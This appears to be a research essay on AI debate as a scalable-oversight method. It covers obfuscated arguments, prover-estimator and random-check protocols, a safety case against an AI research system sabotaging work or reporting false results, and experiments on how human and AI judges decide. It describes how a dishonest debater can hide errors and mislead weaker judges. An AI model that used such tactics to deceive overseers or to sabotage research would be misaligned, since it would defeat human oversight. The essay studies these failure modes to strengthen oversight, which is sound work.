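Suppose that Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to guess. Now he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false, which fits his view that the main claim is false. Alice wins much only if she can find a probability that is badly wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a subclaim at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's 90% probability that it is true will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point.

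According to the theorem, if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can secure a certain minimum average reward whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. Bob may need more computation than Alice, but not enormously more if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

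The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which requires the true answers. The hope is that ordinary training would find something similar. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving also says the theory assumes that Alice and Bob know the same things. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide errors from Bob that she can find herself.

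An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't much affect the main claim. It has stability ρ if the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug works if most studies show a benefit, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps to be right, then ρ = 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

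Honest provers need stability because a dishonest Bob can use the same vague answer as an honest one. Suppose Alice has a correct 100-step argument in which every step matters. Bob can say the conclusion is false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent, and his probability for each step is off by only 1 percentage point, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. Alice can catch him only in tiny errors, so the protocol can't reward her much for such an argument, and true conclusions that have no stable argument will lose. The judge gives up some true answers to avoid accepting obfuscated ones, which is the opposite of Pollock's choice.

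In the same comments, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of the original problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes had always seen the problem as how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge who ignores both does not solve it. On Barnes's reading, stability rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct, and the protocol does not solve the examples in the original report. As one way around this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

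Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. In practice, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that use the same faulty data may look like ten separate reasons to believe a claim, but they should count as only one.

Guan and Hou trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. Their debates were short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the game stops obfuscation. The models had trouble even with honest play. In one transcript, the subclaims barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's role-player put nearly every probability close to 50%.

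### Random checks instead of probabilities

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol. Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true. He only has to work out how much the conclusion depends on each of them:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply her main claim.
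2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors. If it is more sensitive than a fixed limit allows, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a better chance of picking those that matter more.
4. The debate repeats these steps on that subclaim for a fixed number of levels. The judge then checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

Sensitivity here is the same as ρ. If Alice's main claim is false and Bob picks subclaims at random using the best possible strategy, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one she got wrong.

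Suppose Alice says that most published papers support a certain statistical assumption. If she says that two thirds of them do when in fact most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive must not be, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake is enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Here ρ = 50, so Alice loses if the limit is below 50, even if she is telling the truth.

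When the debate has several levels, Bob has to find a false claim at each one, so his chance of catching a false answer is the product of his chances at each level. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches a false answer at least once in 64 debates on average. If the debaters repeat the debate 192 times, a false answer goes uncaught less than 5% of the time. That is a lot of debates, but with 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would involve 99³, or nearly a million, claims.

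The method doesn't help with a long chain. If all 100 steps have to be right and one is wrong, a randomly picked step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. The judge would need about 300 random picks for a 95% chance of finding it, so the judge might as well check all 100 steps. Splitting the chain into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help either, because each split has ρ = 2 and seven levels of splitting reduce Bob's chance to 1 in 128.

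Li and colleagues relax several conditions of prover-estimator debate:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Random-check protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Best strategy for Bob | Depends on how Alice plays | The same whatever Alice does |
| What Bob must work out | Probabilities that Alice can't fault | How much each subclaim matters |
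| Stable argument needed | Yes | Yes |

Training should be easier when each debater has one best strategy that doesn't depend on the other's, but the new protocol works for exactly the same class of problems as the old one. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol's only access to human judgment is through questions to the judge, and the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, then reliably telling true answers from false ones takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. Their own protocol comes close to this, so other protocols of the same kind can't do much better. They suggest that future protocols might rely on further assumptions about how human judgment works, or use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

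Both theorems assume the judge's answers are correct, which matters because the debates are repeated. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 192 debates about 85% of the time. A single loss would then prove very little, so the judge would have to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would.

### The problem's place in a safety case

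The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has worked out where this problem would matter in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a particular AI system is safe to use. The system does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument has four main claims:

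1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The system will not become much less accurate once it is in use.
4. Occasional errors can't do serious harm in this setting.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal but impractical process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge check every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following only one branch. With an obfuscated argument, the full process would eventually find the false step, but the debate would probably miss it. They call this the main way debate could fail to match the ideal process, and one of their key assumptions is that a debate protocol can avoid it. The finished safety case would have to include a proof that the protocol works.

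Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on prover-estimator debate, so it also needs stability. The developer would have to show that slightly changing the probabilities in the ideal process would leave most of its answers correct. Their diagram of the argument leaves the box for this evidence blank because they are not yet sure how to support the claim. They point out that a lack of stability would make the system less useful rather than dangerous, since the protocol would give no answer to unstable questions. But a company that got no answer to most of its research questions might stop using the protocol, and then the protocol's safety would be of little help.

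Nobody knows how often true answers have stable arguments. Many research decisions depend on taste and experience, which people find hard to turn into separate pieces of evidence. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, who helped write the safety case sketch, proposes testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to use it. Irving said in the 2026 interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

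## How human and AI judges decided in debate experiments

A judge who followed Pollock's rules would side with an answer because the arguments for it survived the objections. Actual judges also have their own beliefs, check some claims themselves, and may respond to irrelevant details, such as which argument they read first. Nobody drew argument graphs in the experiments below, but several experiments kept the debates the same and changed something else, which shows how much that change affected the judges' decisions.

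### Human judges and their prior beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports experiments with 507 people who were not experts on the questions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. The debaters wrote at the same time, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. A comparison group questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

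Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question twice, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51% to 49%. It helps to look at who switched:

| | Debate | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The consultant changed more minds than debate did, but moved people toward the wrong answer about as often as toward the right one. Debate mostly moved people toward the right answer, so they seem to respond to something in debates that correlates with the truth.

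Still, three quarters of the people who read a debate kept their first answer. The researchers had also asked everyone a broader question beforehand, such as whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. After the debate, 70% of the people who had answered the broader question correctly picked the true statement, compared with 44% of those who had answered it incorrectly. The second group had improved from 20% but was still less accurate than random guessing.

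The judges may still have reasoned well. In one debate, they had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The honest debater, defending the ban as the true answer, pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater denied that anyone had made supersonic passenger flight work, and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told judges not to look anything up. If a judge treats the two debaters' claims as testimony from equally reliable speakers, the claims defeat each other.

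A judge who remembers Concorde has a further reason to believe the honest debater. Pollock's rules allow the judge to use that reason because they apply to all the information a reasoner has. The same rules will mislead a judge who is sure that such planes never flew. Judges would show belief bias if they kept a belief after the debate had given them a better reason to drop it. The experiment's records don't show how often that happened, because nobody recorded which arguments had been answered.

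The researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to argue against the answer it probably believed was correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuade better when they defend what they already believe, so some of the human judges' improvement may also have come from weaker arguments for the wrong answer rather than from good rebuttals.

After a debate, people's more confident verdicts were more often right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. These confident verdicts made up about a quarter of the total. Talking to a consultant raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not make people more accurate.

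### AI judges with opposite beliefs

The researchers gave the same debates to AI judges. They ran each model with no assigned belief, then told it to hold the true broad belief, and then the false one. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 99 | 17 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 85 | 90 → 95 | 18 → 27 |
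| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 96 | 99 → 100 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 → 91 | 97 → 100 | 4 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 79 | 91 → 93 | 13 → 8 |

With no assigned belief, the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could help only a little. GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though Claude's decline could be due to chance.

The last two columns are more useful here because they come from the same debates. If the judges had decided by the arguments, reading a debate should have narrowed the gap between the two columns. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 the gap widened, and after the debate GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time with one belief and 6% with the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it narrowed, but only from 93 points to 80. For human judges, the gap after the debate was 26 points.

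These results probably overstate how much the models resist changing their beliefs. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may only have been acting out the assigned view.

With a single consultant, Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from its assigned belief and towards whatever the consultant was saying. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Debate may have strengthened the assigned belief because a debate always contains some arguments for what the judge already believes.

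Smaller models also decided differently depending on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect. Both debaters wrote each round at the same time, so the order on the page gave the judge no information, and it makes no difference under Pollock's rules.

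Combining several people's verdicts helped when they judged separately. The researchers grouped the human verdicts in threes and took majority votes, which were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, although people became more confident.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. A copy that disagreed with the other two switched to their answer 54% of the time, while copies in the majority changed their answer only 5% of the time. Pollock held that agreement among witnesses is good evidence only if they reach it independently, and copies of one model don't. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% accuracy after discussion. Those judges also had different assigned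 personalities, so the variety of models may not fully explain the improvement.

### Judges that check and judges that summarize

The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had all the information they needed to check the answer. A proposer wrote a program or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A critic then said whether it agreed, and the two argued for two rounds. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

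The researchers tested the programs and compared the grids with the solutions to determine which answers were right. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of F1 for correct answers and F1 for wrong ones, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also had Claude Opus review a sample of the verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such checking.

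| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

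Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked less once a critic was there and tended to report what the debaters had said instead. The critic in those pairings was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more. Part of the first gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points. No person has checked Claude's labels, but the drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by a few labeling mistakes.

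Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. When a copy of the larger debater replaced the judge in the first pairing, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge caught more errors without a critic.

This is a problem for judging a debate only by applying Pollock's rules to the transcript. A program that did this could identify which objections stand but not which are true, much like the judges that only summarized. The successful judges used objections to decide where to look.

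In one programming task, for example, the program had to build a tree-shaped network whose branch sizes add up to a given total. For a network of three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples that came with the problem, plus one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic explained how to work out the smallest total, the judge made up a new test and found the mistake.

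In a puzzle debate, the proposer's answer contained two copies of the original grid. The critic objected to this but then dropped the point. The judge went back to it, saw that none of the five examples repeated the grid in this way, and correctly rejected the answer. Under Pollock's rules the objection still counts, because abandoning an argument doesn't defeat it, though competitive debaters would say that the critic had given it up.

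The gpt-oss judge made the opposite mistake. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input in its last speech, but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table showing that the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which did not exist. It approved the program with 99% confidence, even though the critic was right that the program failed on this input and the proposer had no turn left to answer.

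Judges that do their own checking can also invent objections. In another debate, both debaters correctly described a program that passed all ten tests. The judge rejected it anyway, citing a bug that the line before it clearly prevented. The researchers had instructed the judge to verify the code itself, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make something up. A judge limited to the transcript would have been right in this case but might have missed the error in the tree program.

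Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the answer key. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same researchers found that judges approved 90% of the answers marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One problem asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, which counted as an error. A review found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

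### Whether replies change the verdict

Under Pollock's rules, a reply that defeats an objection reinstates the answer, so a judge who tracks which rebuttals still stand should take replies into account.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this indirectly by showing judges only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening position. Adding the later speeches changed few verdicts: 1 of 120 for Gemini 3 Flash, 7 of 119 for Opus 4.5 and 36 of 976 for Qwen3.5-35B. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed 132 of 988, mostly from rejecting the proposer to approving it, but this did not make it more accurate.

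A reply can help the judge accept a correct answer only if the critic has wrongly attacked that answer, and the better critics rarely did. They wrongly objected in about 1 of the Gemini debates, 2 of the Opus debates and 34 of the 976 debates with the larger Qwen models. In the Qwen debates, the judge rejected a correct answer 3.4% of the time whether or not it saw the replies, but with so few wrong objections to answer, this does not show that judges ignore replies.

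The replies may have been poor, or the judge may have checked the objection and made the same mistake as the critic. In one case, the critic traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that changed the result. The proposer pointed out the missing line, which undercuts the objection completely, and the critic repeated itself. To find out whether judges notice replies like this, researchers would need many more debates with a mistaken critic and a proposer who answers well.

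### Fact checks that mislead

In one small experiment, letting judges check a few facts made their decisions worse. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three imaginary continents, and two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about them, three times each. The debaters could read the descriptions. The judge could not, but could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

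| Questions allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made only about 6 errors in 318 debates when it could check nothing, which suggests that the lies weren't very good. It made about 30 errors when it could ask two questions. It made none when it could ask 20, but the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates. Some of the changes in the smaller judge's results could easily be due to chance.

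The experimenter then read the debates that judges got right without asking questions but wrong when they could ask them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the fact-checking model marked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater as false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government paid and didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker answered no, when it should have answered that the text did not address the question.

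Even a correct "no" should have counted less against the honest debater. Suppose Alice says the outage began exactly two minutes after the update, and a check shows it was two minutes and ten seconds. Her exact figure is wrong, but the argument from timing works just as well with "about two minutes". In an argument graph, a false detail undermines only the steps that depend on it, but these judges seem to have let one discredit the honest debater's whole case.

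About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors followed a different pattern. The judge asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

This is a serious problem for any method that looks for claims nobody has defeated. Suppose Alice says that the update was the largest of the year. Bob ignores this, because the size of an update doesn't show that it caused the outage. The judge looks it up and finds that Alice is right. Her claim is now undefeated, but it still gives no reason to blame the update. Pollock's rules avoid the mistake only if whoever draws the graph leaves out the link from the size of the update to the cause of the outage. If they include that link, nothing attacks it, because Bob didn't respond.

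Bob's silence is reasonable, since answering every true but irrelevant remark would use up his space. A debater who knows that the judge can check only one or two facts has a reason to fill a speech with claims that will pass a check. Before checking a claim, a judge could ask which answer it would favor if true, and skip it if it would favor neither. Li and colleagues' random-check protocol similarly picks claims more often when the conclusion depends on them more.

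### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's job easier by having the two models work together. The models look for the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. If they still disagree after five turns, the judge should at least have a narrower question to settle.

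They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in graduate-level subjects, choosing only questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Right answers, on average |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
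| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could agree | 62.1% |

A random choice between the two models' answers would be right 50% of the time, so on average the debates did not help these judges tell which model was right. Reading two separate arguments worked better. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, accuracy on the hardest set of questions was only about a third, which means the judge often chose the wrong side or an answer that neither model had given.

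The discussions did better, but the judge's ability to resolve disagreements doesn't explain why, since GPT-4o-mini had to choose between the models only 12 times. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The verdict therefore depended almost entirely on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its turns, going from wrong to right in 50% of turns and from right to wrong in 36%.

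OpenAI's 2019 rules let judges accept anything both debaters agreed on. On these questions, that would have been a mistake nearly four times in ten. Agreement was still somewhat better evidence than a debate, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. The advantage also disappeared with stronger judges in a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where the two stronger groups of judges did about 3 or 4 points better with ordinary debate.

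### Earlier experiments with hidden evidence

In most earlier experiments where debate worked well, the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate beat a single consultant when the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of task, and that debaters selected to be more persuasive helped them more. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters on some tasks. On those tasks, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

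These results suggest that much of the early success came from debaters finding and quoting useful passages. To explain the poor results with AI judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly suggests that debate helps most when it supplies facts a judge lacks and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. If that is right, the verdicts in the early experiments may have depended more on what the debaters revealed than on who won the exchange of rebuttals. Debaters trained against a fixed judge can also learn to exploit its weaknesses.

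### Unanswered claims in the existing transcripts

None of these experiments reports how unanswered claims affected verdicts. The behavior reviews in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* record whether the judge did its own checking, relied on what the debaters said, or constructed an explanation for a wrong verdict, but not whether anyone had answered a particular claim. That study and the one with 507 people both have public code and data, so other researchers could label which claims went unanswered.

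The programming debates are the best place to start because many of their claims are about what a program does with a certain input, and researchers can check these by running the program. They could label each claim as true or false and as answered or unanswered, then use the labels to calculate the two rates needed to work out how strongly a lack of reply supports a claim. They could also see whether judges were more likely to accept unanswered claims, and whether the judges were right to do so.

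In these debates, both sides write at the same time, so nobody can reply to a new claim made in the last round, and the lack of a reply is not evidence for it. If judges trust such a claim as much as an unanswered one from the first round, they are ignoring whether the other side had a chance to answer.

Comparing answered and unanswered claims could mislead, because debaters choose what to answer. Editing the transcripts would be better. Researchers could take a debate in which Bob answers a claim, delete only that answer, and ask the same AI judge for a new verdict. They could also insert a good answer to a claim that Bob ignored. If the verdict depends on which claims have been rebutted, it should change when the edited claim matters to the conclusion and stay the same when it doesn't.

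This experiment would be cheap with AI judges. The 976 debates between the larger Qwen models cost about $58, and judging an edited transcript takes only one more call to a model. Each human judge could read only one version, so an experiment with human judges would need far more people. This would also be the first test to run for the error that the smaller Llama judge made. Deleting the replies to true but irrelevant claims should change no verdicts, so the test would count how many do change.
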